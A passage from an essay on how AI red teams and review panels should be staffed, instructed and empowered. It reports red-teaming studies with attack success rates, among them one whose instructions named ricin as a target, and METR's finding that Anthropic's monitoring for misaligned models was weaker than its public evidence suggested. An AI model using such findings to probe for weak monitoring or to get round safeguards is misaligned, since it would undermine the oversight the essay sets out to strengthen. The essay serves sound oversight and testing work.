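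Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing. Participants could also be hurt when their attacks failed. One was ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the model call people like them inferior. Kim and colleagues suggest also counting good answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed even when the model isn't insulting.

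Participants also reported benefits, including pride in their skill, a better understanding of how a chatbot can mislead, and the hope of protecting others. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. The harms are better established than the benefits, because they were measured before and after the session, while the benefits were described in interviews with the researchers straight afterwards. Nobody followed the participants up to see how long either lasted. The study also had no comparison group that attacked models about some other stereotype, so it's unclear how much of the distress came from the insults being about the participants themselves.

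Few workplaces offer the care that these participants received, and most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about had no formal psychological support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one tester said. At one company, managers reassigned the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because they thought the women were less likely to quit. An organisation could count that team as a success for diversity even though it had given the worst work to the people who found it hardest to refuse.

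Screening can exclude the people who know most about a harm. It removed only 6% of the Korean applicants, but it might remove a large share of suitable testers for a chatbot that serves survivors of violence. Those people should be able to contribute their knowledge without having to provoke the abuse themselves. The organisers could offer them other work, such as planning the tests or reading selected answers with a counsellor present.

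### How instructions limit what testers find

In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues published *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which describes an experiment that varied the instructions and kept the tester the same. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. For the experiment, they took five real sets of instructions, including the ones from the Korean study, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail.

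The instructions came in 45 versions. An AI agent generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the answers. For physical harm, the broad instructions named only "physical harm", the intermediate ones named loss of life, and the most specific ones added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Very specific |
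| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions made attacks more successful only for psychological harm, and only at the most specific level. For physical harm, 13.9% of the attacks based on broad instructions succeeded against one well-guarded model, compared with only about 5% of those based on more detailed ones, probably because a specific request, such as one about ricin, is easy to recognise and refuse.

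Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). These two results are weaker because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically multiplied or divided the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The number of faults a red team finds therefore depends partly on its instructions. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

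The testers were AI agents, and people might behave differently. A bored or annoyed person may ignore the instructions and try something better, which is one reason to hire people. But testers with 45 minutes and a form to fill in will mostly follow its instructions.

Diverse recruits may therefore add little if their brief is narrow. Suppose the city hires carers to test the housing benefit model, and each has a 50% chance of spotting the error about irregular payments if they examine how the model treats income. With an open brief, one carer gives the city a 50% chance of finding the error. If the city instead asks testers to make the model produce insults, perhaps one carer in ten will look at income anyway. Each carer then has a 5% chance of finding the error, and three together have a 14% chance. The city would need 14 carers with the narrow brief to match one with the open brief.

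An open brief also has a drawback, because most testers may try the same easy attacks, as the early crowds did. A reasonable compromise is to assign testers the harms the city has already listed and reserve perhaps a third of each session for whatever they think the list omits. Nobody has tested that proportion, but the city would at least learn whether the unassigned time produces anything new.

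### What counts as a successful attack

A fault that a tester finds won't affect the results if the organisers' definition of success doesn't cover it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that judged the answers.

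Wan and colleagues then had eight such automated judges assess the same 1,040 answers from two models. All eight agreed on 928 of them, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered successful attacks.

One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Another judge rated the second model as more vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), largely because that judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human annotator found little difference between the models.

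Part of the disagreement is about whether an attack succeeds whenever the model follows the instruction or only when the answer could hurt someone. If a chatbot plays a snobbish interviewer because a person asked it to, it's debatable whether it has done harm. The Korean participants faced this problem too, and some of the answers they rated ambiguous came from prompts they felt had asked for the stereotype too directly.

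The human labels came from one annotator, a limitation that Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who can program can tell whether harmful code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The same applies to benefits. If a polite, fluent letter wrongly counts a carer's back payment as monthly income, most standard judges would call it safe because it contains no insults or dangerous instructions. Many people who have never claimed benefits would also miss the error. The city should therefore have carers help write the definition of a fault before testing starts.

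### What testers and committees can borrow from each other

The comparison below describes common arrangements, and there are exceptions in every row.

| | Red-teamers | Committee members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The developer or its contractor chooses, usually for skill at attacking systems | Management or an appointing authority chooses, usually for a profession or position |
| Pay | Salary, contract, session fee or prize | Often nothing beyond the salary from another job |
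| Time | From half an hour to two weeks on one system | Months or years in the role, but perhaps only hours on each system |
| Access | The running system, sometimes without safeguards | Often documents and presentations |
| Say over release | Normally none | Advice, and sometimes a vote |

Even an eminent tester usually has no say in whether a system is released. AISI's finding about attacks on outsiders' software appeared in the same card that announced Astra's release. OpenAI had added monitoring to the public version, which may have been an adequate response, but it was OpenAI that decided whether it was adequate.

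Committees could have their members test systems, as red teams do. A member who spends half a day trying to break the housing benefit model will ask better questions than one who has read a summary of its accuracy. Committees could also bring in testers for a single session when a review needs knowledge that no member has. At the Korean rate, fees for 20 claimants would come to $760, although staff and psychological support would cost more.

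The precautions from the Korean study would also suit committees. Members who review hateful or violent answers should be told in advance what they will see and be able to stop without losing their fee. Committee work seems less stressful than red-teaming, but a member from an affected group may have to read insults about that group and then argue with colleagues about whether the insults matter.

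Red teams could adopt some of the practices that help make committees independent. Someone other than the developer should choose at least a few testers, and every tester should disclose any hope of more work from the developer. Some testers should also return for the next version, because a person hired for one session never learns whether the company fixed the fault they found or only blocked the exact wording that exposed it.

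Committees can also question whether a system should exist, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. Testers are normally instructed as if the launch were already decided, but they could raise such objections too if the report form had a space for them and somebody passed them on to the committee.

Red-teamers and committee members would gain most from working on the test instructions together. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people outside the developer first help to define the problem and the setting, and that their answers guide the red-teaming. On the housing benefit panel, the carer and the welfare lawyer could draft the list of harms with a security specialist, who would know which ones a tester can provoke in an afternoon. The committee should then receive the list of faults together with the instructions, the definition of success and the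 hours spent on each harm, so that it can see which harms nobody looked for and ask for another round before it gives its advice.

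## Setting seat numbers and voting rules

A panel can pass a faulty system even though one of its members knows about the fault. Suppose three members of the housing benefit panel have read that the model will shorten the wait for a decision and make fewer arithmetic mistakes than staff do. The carer also knows that the model misreads irregular payments, the lawyer knows that its refusals give no reason a tribunal could examine, and the caseworker knows that busy colleagues will approve drafts unread. If all five points matter equally, each member sees two reasons to launch and one reason not to, so all three vote to launch, even though together they know three reasons against launching and only two in favour.

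Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile when different members hold different deciding facts, so nobody can see the right answer alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. Each would vote to convict, although their combined evidence favours acquittal.

### Why groups overlook what one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. All three had four bad points. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The members of each group still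 had all the information between them, but only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. In the version that slanted the information towards candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, similar to the earlier formula for detecting faults. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all five panel members know will come up 83% of the time, but a fact that only one of them knows will come up just 30%. Stasser and Titus also argue that people mostly mention points that support what they already prefer.

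Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. According to the summary in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups discussed substantially more shared than unique information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports from the same analysis that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information.

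Mentioning the fact may not be enough to change the decision. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals the full exchange of information, but most of those who had started with misleading information still missed the right answer. They judged new evidence by how well it fitted their first preference. An engineer who expects the model to launch may hear the carer out and conclude that the carer's case is unusual.

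Stasser and Titus limited their model to questions of judgement, where there is no agreed way of proving an answer. A warning should therefore have a better chance of being accepted if somebody can demonstrate the fault. If an engineer enters five real payment histories and the model gets four of them wrong, the panel no longer has to take the carer's word for it. It makes sense to test a warning wherever possible before discussing how much the fault matters.

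### What lay members do on medical ethics boards

The students in these experiments were equals, which members of a review body often aren't. The institutional review boards that oversee medical research in the United States have had mixed membership for decades. Federal rules require each board to include at least one person whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no tie to the institution.

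For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) observed 17 meetings and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. A board usually assigns each study to a few designated reviewers. Community members were seldom the main reviewer and were hesitant to take that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same position, though they raised confidentiality more often. They played a much larger part when they weren't designated reviewers, and then focused on the information for patients in the consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view of the study more than they represented a community.

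In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) found that chairs and main reviewers at eight leading medical centres contributed substantially to discussions, while other members contributed little. The lack of lead roles therefore matters, because a community member who is never the main reviewer is missing one of the two roles whose holders contributed substantially.

Lay members' own accounts are mixed. For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 lay members from 11 boards. Almost all (94%) described their experience with the scientists as positive, and the same share named simpler consent forms as their main contribution. But 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected, even though most were well educated and experienced. According to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*,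 72% had graduate or professional degrees, and they had served for more than eight years on average.

One member, who had a background in research, asked whether two adverse events in a drug study could have happened because patients weren't taking the drug as instructed. The others looked at this member "like you just landed from Krypton" and carried on without answering, though there may have been a good answer. A benefit claimant with no degree could expect at least as much trouble getting an answer from a panel of engineers.

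For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators, and found that practice varied widely, even within one institution, with some lay members reviewing whole studies and others reading only consent forms. One chair said that the board gave community members' opinions extra weight when deciding whether to postpone a study, and that an unclear consent form was enough to postpone it.

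These studies are better evidence of who speaks than of what difference it makes. A clearer consent form is a real benefit, but the studies don't show how many patients avoided harm because a lay member was present. Boards also chose their own lay members, often by word of mouth, so a board may have had active lay members simply because its chair wanted them.

### One seat, several seats or half

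The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* reports that a trainer of lay members found many boards of 20 to 25 people with only one independent member. On the boards she visited in New York, independent members were few and mostly quiet. Recommendations and practice elsewhere give independent members more seats. The British figure below comes from *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*.

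| Source of the number | Seats |
| --- | --- |
| US federal rules | One nonscientist and one outsider, who may be the same person |
| Two US advisory bodies, 2001 and 2003 | At least 25% public or unaffiliated members |
| Research ethics committees in Britain's health service | One-third lay members, on committees of up to 18 |
| Western IRB, an independent American review company | Usually three nonscientists on a panel of nine |

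These seat numbers look like judgement calls. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that World Health Organization guidance calls for enough lay members to influence decisions meaningfully. That describes the aim but doesn't specify how many seats are needed.

The usual argument for a threshold is critical mass, the idea that a minority starts to influence a group only once it reaches a certain size. The student experiment offers some support for this. Seven groups chose the right candidate, A, even though the information was split among their members, and all seven had at least two members who preferred A from the start. Based on how many members preferred A overall, we would expect about nine groups to have two or more supporters by chance, so groups with that many apparently succeeded most of the time.

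Lone dissenters also did badly across the whole experiment. In 25 groups, three members agreed at the start and the fourth preferred another candidate. The fourth member's choice never won. In another 16 groups, two members agreed and the other two each preferred a different candidate. A candidate with only one supporter at the start won in three of these groups.

This is weak evidence for a rule of two. Two people made up half of each group but would make up only a sixth of a panel of 12. Stasser and Titus also noticed the pattern afterwards and did not set up groups with one or two supporters to compare them. Each pair shared an opinion about a candidate, while two lay members may not share a view. A carer and a tenant facing eviction are both "lay", but each may be the only person on the panel who understands their problem.

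Counting how many members could confirm each serious fault is therefore more useful. The city can't afford two carers, two tenants and two members from every other group, but it can have a second carer on call to read the same draft letters and say whether the first carer's complaint is typical.

A single claimant seat costs the least and may be enough for faults that are easy to demonstrate. But if members attend 80% of meetings, a panel with one claimant has no claimant at a fifth of its meetings. With two claimants who miss meetings independently, that falls to 4%. A second claimant also lets the panel hear where claimants disagree. To address intimidation, Western IRB tries to choose people who can disagree with physicians. This probably works, but it will exclude some quiet people who notice a lot.

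Parity, with half the seats for affected people and their advocates, gives them real voting strength if they agree with each other. It suits a body that decides how much harm is acceptable, since affected people will bear the harm. On a body that looks for faults, the city must give up specialists or enlarge the panel to reach parity, and in the analysis of 65 studies, larger groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone already knew. Small changes in size may not matter, since Sharika and colleagues found no clear difference in success among groups of three to six.

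For a fault-finding panel of eight or nine, three seats for people from affected groups seems a reasonable start, with at least two of the three able to recognise the fault that would do the most harm. A body that mainly weighs trade-offs should give these groups closer to half its seats.

### Getting the facts out before the vote

Procedural rules can partly make up for small numbers. Each rule below except the majority vote protects against a different way a warning can be lost. The majority vote mainly protects the developer from a single unreasonable member.

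| Procedure | What it prevents | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate written findings before discussion | A fact that one person knows never comes up | A few days, and more reading |
| Fixed speaking order | An early verdict from a senior member silences others | Longer meetings |
| Majority vote | One stubborn member blocks a sound system | Little delay, but a lone warning loses |
| Veto limited to a member's field | Members who don't understand a fault outvote the one who does | Delay, and deadlock if nobody can lift the veto |
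| Published dissent | A bland summary hides a serious warning | Drafting time, and positions that are harder to give up |

Written findings work only if other people read them. In the student experiment, every member privately wrote down what they remembered about the candidates before the discussion, and most groups still failed. The researchers used these notes as a memory test and didn't circulate them. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 research review, reports that recalling information before a meeting makes people more likely to mention what only they know. The student experiment doesn't contradict this, because it had no comparison group that skipped the recall task.

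The housing benefit panel could ask each member to send the secretary a list of the model's faults, with evidence for each, three days before the meeting. The secretary would circulate the combined list without names. Members should not say yet whether the city ought to launch the model, because once people have a preference, they tend to judge new facts by it.

At the meeting, members should speak in the order of the list, starting with faults that only one member reported, and the chair should give an opinion last. British health research committees have two members who read each application closely and open the discussion. The city could do the same and give one of the two places to someone from an affected group. To avoid the hesitation that Lidz and colleagues found, it could limit this person's role to a part of the system they know, such as the letters and the appeal process. The experiments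 described here didn't test speaking order by itself, so the main evidence for it is how much lead reviewers dominate real boards.

The evidence for active chairing is better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task in an online chat. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too soon. It had no access to the right answer. With this facilitator, the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

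Some of that gain may have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging better. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, right or wrong. Groups also left out most of the six facts that members privately held about the best candidate, bringing up an average of 1.7 without a facilitator and 2.3 when the facilitator addressed the whole group. A human chair could do all three of the facilitator's jobs, though the experiment didn't compare a human chair with the facilitator or show which job helped most.

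*Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper also predicts less benefit when the profile is more deeply hidden. A devil's advocate who has never claimed benefits can question whether the letters are clear but won't know about the carer's payments.

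### Majorities, near-unanimity and limited vetoes

Voting rules trade off the risk of approving faulty systems against the risk of blocking sound ones. Suppose each of five members votes independently, with a 60% chance of voting against a faulty system and a 20% chance of voting against a sound one.

| Votes needed to approve | Faulty systems stopped | Sound systems stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
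| Three of five | 68% | 6% |
| Four of five | 91% | 26% |
| All five | 99% | 67% |

Requiring four votes seems reasonable if a faulty launch would do much more harm than a delay. Requiring unanimity would block so many sound systems that managers would soon try to bypass the panel. One of the hospital boards described earlier requires a unanimous vote, which may work if its members keep discussing a problem until the developer fixes it.

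The 2003 recommendation of 25% unaffiliated members came with a rule that boards should aim for consensus and, failing that, approve a study only with three-quarters of the votes. On a board of 12 with three unaffiliated members, the other nine hold exactly three-quarters of the votes and can approve a study over the objections of all three. If four of the 12 are unaffiliated, the other eight are one vote short. Under this rule, a minority meant to be able to stop a release needs more than a quarter of the seats.

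A model with a hidden fault will often pass even under a higher approval threshold. Suppose the carer is certain to vote against the model, while each of the other four members has only a 10% chance of doing so because they don't understand the problem. A simple majority rule stops the model 5% of the time, and a four-fifths rule stops it 34% of the time. Only a unanimity rule reliably lets the carer stop the model, but it also lets any other member block it for any reason.

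A veto limited to the member's own field is a compromise. The carer could hold up the launch because of how the model treats carers' income, but not because of its security or its price. Klitzman's chair described an informal version, in which an unclear consent form was enough to postpone a study. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an AI company's ethics board might be able to veto or at least delay a deployment, depending on its powers. Their suggestion concerns the whole board, but a panel can give one member a narrower version of this power.

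A member who vetoes a system should have to name the fault in writing and say what evidence would settle it. An independent person who knows the field would then have, say, ten working days to uphold or lift the veto. If each of five members wrongly vetoes 5% of sound systems, the panel will hold up 23% of them, for an average delay of about two working days across all sound systems. That delay seems acceptable for a benefits model. It may do more harm with an urgent security fix, which could have a shorter deadline.

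The rules also need to cover what happens if nobody decides in time. Managers can wait out a veto that lapses, but if the veto stands, one member can block a release indefinitely. For a system that could stop somebody's rent payments, an indefinite block is easier to accept because the city can keep using its existing process in the meantime.

Field vetoes don't suit objections to having the system at all, such as those the recipients' council raised in Amsterdam. No single member has special authority over whether a city should profile its residents. The panel should vote on such an objection separately and send the result, with the reasons on both sides, to whoever is accountable for the decision.

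### Publishing dissent

When a body can only advise, the reasons behind the votes may matter more than the result. An official who reads that a panel "supported the launch with some reservations" can't tell whether one member had a minor complaint about the design or the only security specialist thought the model would leak bank details. An official also can't tell from a drug committee's nine-to-four vote whether the four in the minority knew the most about the side effect. Officials can learn this from a short signed dissent placed next to the majority's answer.

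Without such a channel, members who disagree may have little choice but to stay quiet or leave. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations got attention, but members can protest this way only once.

Publishing dissents can make compromise harder, because people are reluctant to abandon a position they have signed. The panel can reduce this problem by collecting dissents only after the final vote and letting members withdraw them if the developer fixes the fault. If, for example, the security specialist's dissent explains how to extract claimants' files, the panel should disclose immediately that there was a dissent but withhold the details until the flaw is fixed.

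## Giving members access, protection and authority

A veto or a signed dissent helps only if the member has seen enough of the system to find a fault and is free to describe it. Both conditions depend largely on the member's terms of appointment. Those terms also affect who joins, because some people decline a seat after reading them.

### The agreement that two statisticians would not sign

In 2020, after the pandemic stopped England's school exams, the exams regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teacher-assessed grades. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) had written to Ofqual in April to warn of some of the difficulties, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. The RSS welcomed Ofqual's technical advisory group but thought too many of the group's members worked for the government or had worked for an exams regulator, so it offered two of its own Fellows.

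The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, later wrote that Ofqual would consider the two only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave the society "real concern". They refused, and Ofqual went ahead without them.

In August, Ofqual and the society still disagreed about what the agreement would have prevented. Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* quotes Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, saying that it "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and covers only confidential information shared within the group. The society said the terms would have gagged its experts for five years, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*. Its chief executive told Tes that a lawyer had called the agreement "very widely drafted". Taylor also wrote that the society had received assurances on 3 July (Ofqual, 2020), but Ashby and Witherspoon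 (2020) disputed his account three days after his letter.

Both readings of the agreement could be right in practice. If the group had discussed how the model treats small schools, that discussion would have been confidential. A member who criticised the model on this point a year later might have had to show that the criticism came from elsewhere, so a cautious member would have kept quiet. Ashby and Witherspoon accepted that members should not give a running commentary, so a duty of silence that ended on results day might have satisfied everyone.

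A week before England's results came out, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) criticised grade adjustments based mainly on schools' past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. England's model relied heavily on both. Such a model would be unlikely to give an outstanding pupil the top grade if nobody at their school had earned it in recent years.

Teachers can't reliably rank pupils of similar ability. Suppose a teacher's estimate of each pupil's mark has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of four marks. The teacher would put two pupils who would really score 12 marks apart in the wrong order only 2% of the time, but this rises to 36% for pupils two marks apart. Such close pairs are most common in the middle of a class. When a grade boundary falls between two of these pupils, the model uses the teacher's ranking as if it were certain, even though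 it is close to a guess. The society pointed out that statisticians have methods for taking this uncertainty into account.

After widespread criticism of the results, the authorities dropped the model and used the teachers' assessments. The two Fellows might not have prevented this. Ofqual already had statistical experts, and the society had published a warning in May. But outsiders couldn't check the final model in advance, because Ofqual consulted exam boards on it and not the public, according to the regulator's minutes reported in Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020). Ofqual had asked groups representing students about the earlier proposals, according to its *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020).

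An academic or advocate who comments on exams in public gives up part of the job by agreeing to five years of silence, while a consultant who never speaks to journalists gives up almost nothing. Taylor complained that the society was casting doubt on the people who had signed, and there is no sign that the signers were less honest. Still, terms like these will tend to leave a panel short of public critics.

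### Access, time and technical help

Suppose the housing benefit model mishandles one in eight of the payment patterns that carers have. A carer who tries four randomly chosen patterns has a 41% chance of finding the fault, and one who tries 20 has a 93% chance. If each test takes 15 minutes, the first carer needs an hour with the system and the second needs five hours. The carer should choose the patterns rather than the vendor.

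Members need to test the whole system, not only the model inside it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. In the city's case, the model might read income correctly in a demonstration but receive the wrong figure from the payments database once staff start using it.

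Access to raw test results matters too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used a model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". An error like this matters more when few people answer, and METR also criticised the sample size. Someone who has only the summary is unlikely to catch such an error.

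Most lay members will need a technical adviser to turn their suspicions into tests. For example, a carer might say that an allowance often arrives two months late and all at once. The adviser could write 50 payment histories with that pattern and run them through the system, and the carer could read the resulting letters. To do this, the adviser needs access to the system as well as an hour at the meeting to explain it.

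### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access makes. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the August report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

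Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security rather than to look better, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

METR had different terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

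| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR had weaker rights in October but had nothing redacted, perhaps because a light review contained few secrets. With deeper access it learned more, but it could publish less of the evidence for its conclusions. A review body that negotiates access but not publication terms may reach well-founded conclusions that outsiders cannot check.

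In its November findings, published in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't see that evidence, they can't find out whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

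METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This right is modest, but without it readers might assume that the published evidence was complete. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader terms. Six METR employees now work in its offices with tools and access similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories, but it decides what falls within those categories.

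A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had answered "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. Giving up the veto doesn't fully meet this objection, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later ask them to leave. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

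### Reasons for secrecy and how to meet them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic described the November redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects a commercial advantage, but people who fear a race between developers might also want it kept secret.

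Personal data is a third reason. When Ofqual set up a panel of outside experts for a data-sharing project later in 2020, it stressed the need to protect students' identities and to take care with small groups and single schools (Ofqual, 2020). The city would have the same problem if it gave its panel real claimants' files.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is young and has no settled methods. Unlike an accountant, who can check secret books against known rules, an evaluator of a frontier model is partly inventing the rules. Other researchers need to see the evidence to tell whether those rules make sense.

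The arrangements below can reduce the conflict, though none removes it.

| Reason for secrecy | Arrangement for members | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers could use the details | Cleared members read everything and answer the others' questions | The severity now, and the details after a fix |
| Competitors could copy the work | Members read it on the developer's premises and have no ties to competitors | Conclusions, rough figures and a list of what is missing |
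| Files identify individuals | Members use invented files with realistic patterns | Totals that don't single out small groups |

Cleared members are people vetted and approved to see secret material. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation similarly reads secret intelligence and publishes reports that leave it out. On a mixed panel, vetting may deny clearance to many of the people affected by benefit or policing systems, because it often looks at debts, criminal records and foreign connections. A panel should have at least two cleared members, so that the others don't depend on one person's word, and should let the others put written questions to them. A tenant, for example, needs to know whether someone could extract bank details from the model and whether the city has fixed the problem, but not how to extract them.

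Much of the information affected people need isn't secret. For example, claimants will receive the refusal letter, so the vendor can hardly call its wording a trade secret.

Before publication, reviewers should see both the full and the redacted text so they can tell whether the cuts would mislead the public. Anthropic gave METR drafts of both versions of an earlier report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If the reviewer and the developer disagree about a cut, someone who works for neither should decide, perhaps the city's ombudsman.

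### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon had promised to consult its AI ethics board, most of whose members later resigned in protest. *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) describes members with expertise in areas such as computer science, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. The resigning members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had, for a time, influenced some of the company's decisions.

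In 2022, Axon's ethics board considered a pilot programme for drones armed with Tasers. According to Input, the police would have used the drones only where they might keep an officer from firing a gun. The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reports that the board voted against the pilot and said Axon hadn't considered all the possible safety risks. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan. It would station armed drones in schools and other potential targets, and surround them with cameras that stream live video. Before the announcement, the board members had pleaded with the company to pull back.

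Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, out of 11 to 13 depending on the account. Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, chief executive Rick Smith calls it unfortunate that they left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, replies that Axon was years from having a product and had no need to jump "over the head of the board".

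The order of events supports Friedman. Axon could have asked for the board's technical questions before making the announcement. The only penalty for breaking its promise to consult was the embarrassment of resignations. That penalty worked in this case, but the plan involved armed drones in schools and made national news. If nine people resigned from the housing benefit panel, perhaps only a local newspaper would report it. The resignations also removed nine critics from later decisions. Reilly, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, notes that the company went on to buy a maker of military drones.

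Two terms might have helped. One would require a new review whenever a developer substantially changes a system's purpose, location or users. Another would let members publish a joint objection without resigning, so they could get the publicity and keep their influence.

### OpenAI's council and the planned adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers whose role is to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says he hadn't told his staff beforehand.

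The council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder also reports that the company's age detection system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

The planned mode was limited to text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. The company said it wanted to work on other products first, and also cited internal concerns and technical challenges. The council's opposition may have been among those concerns, but OpenAI didn't say so, and the age detection problem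 might have caused a delay even if there had been no council.

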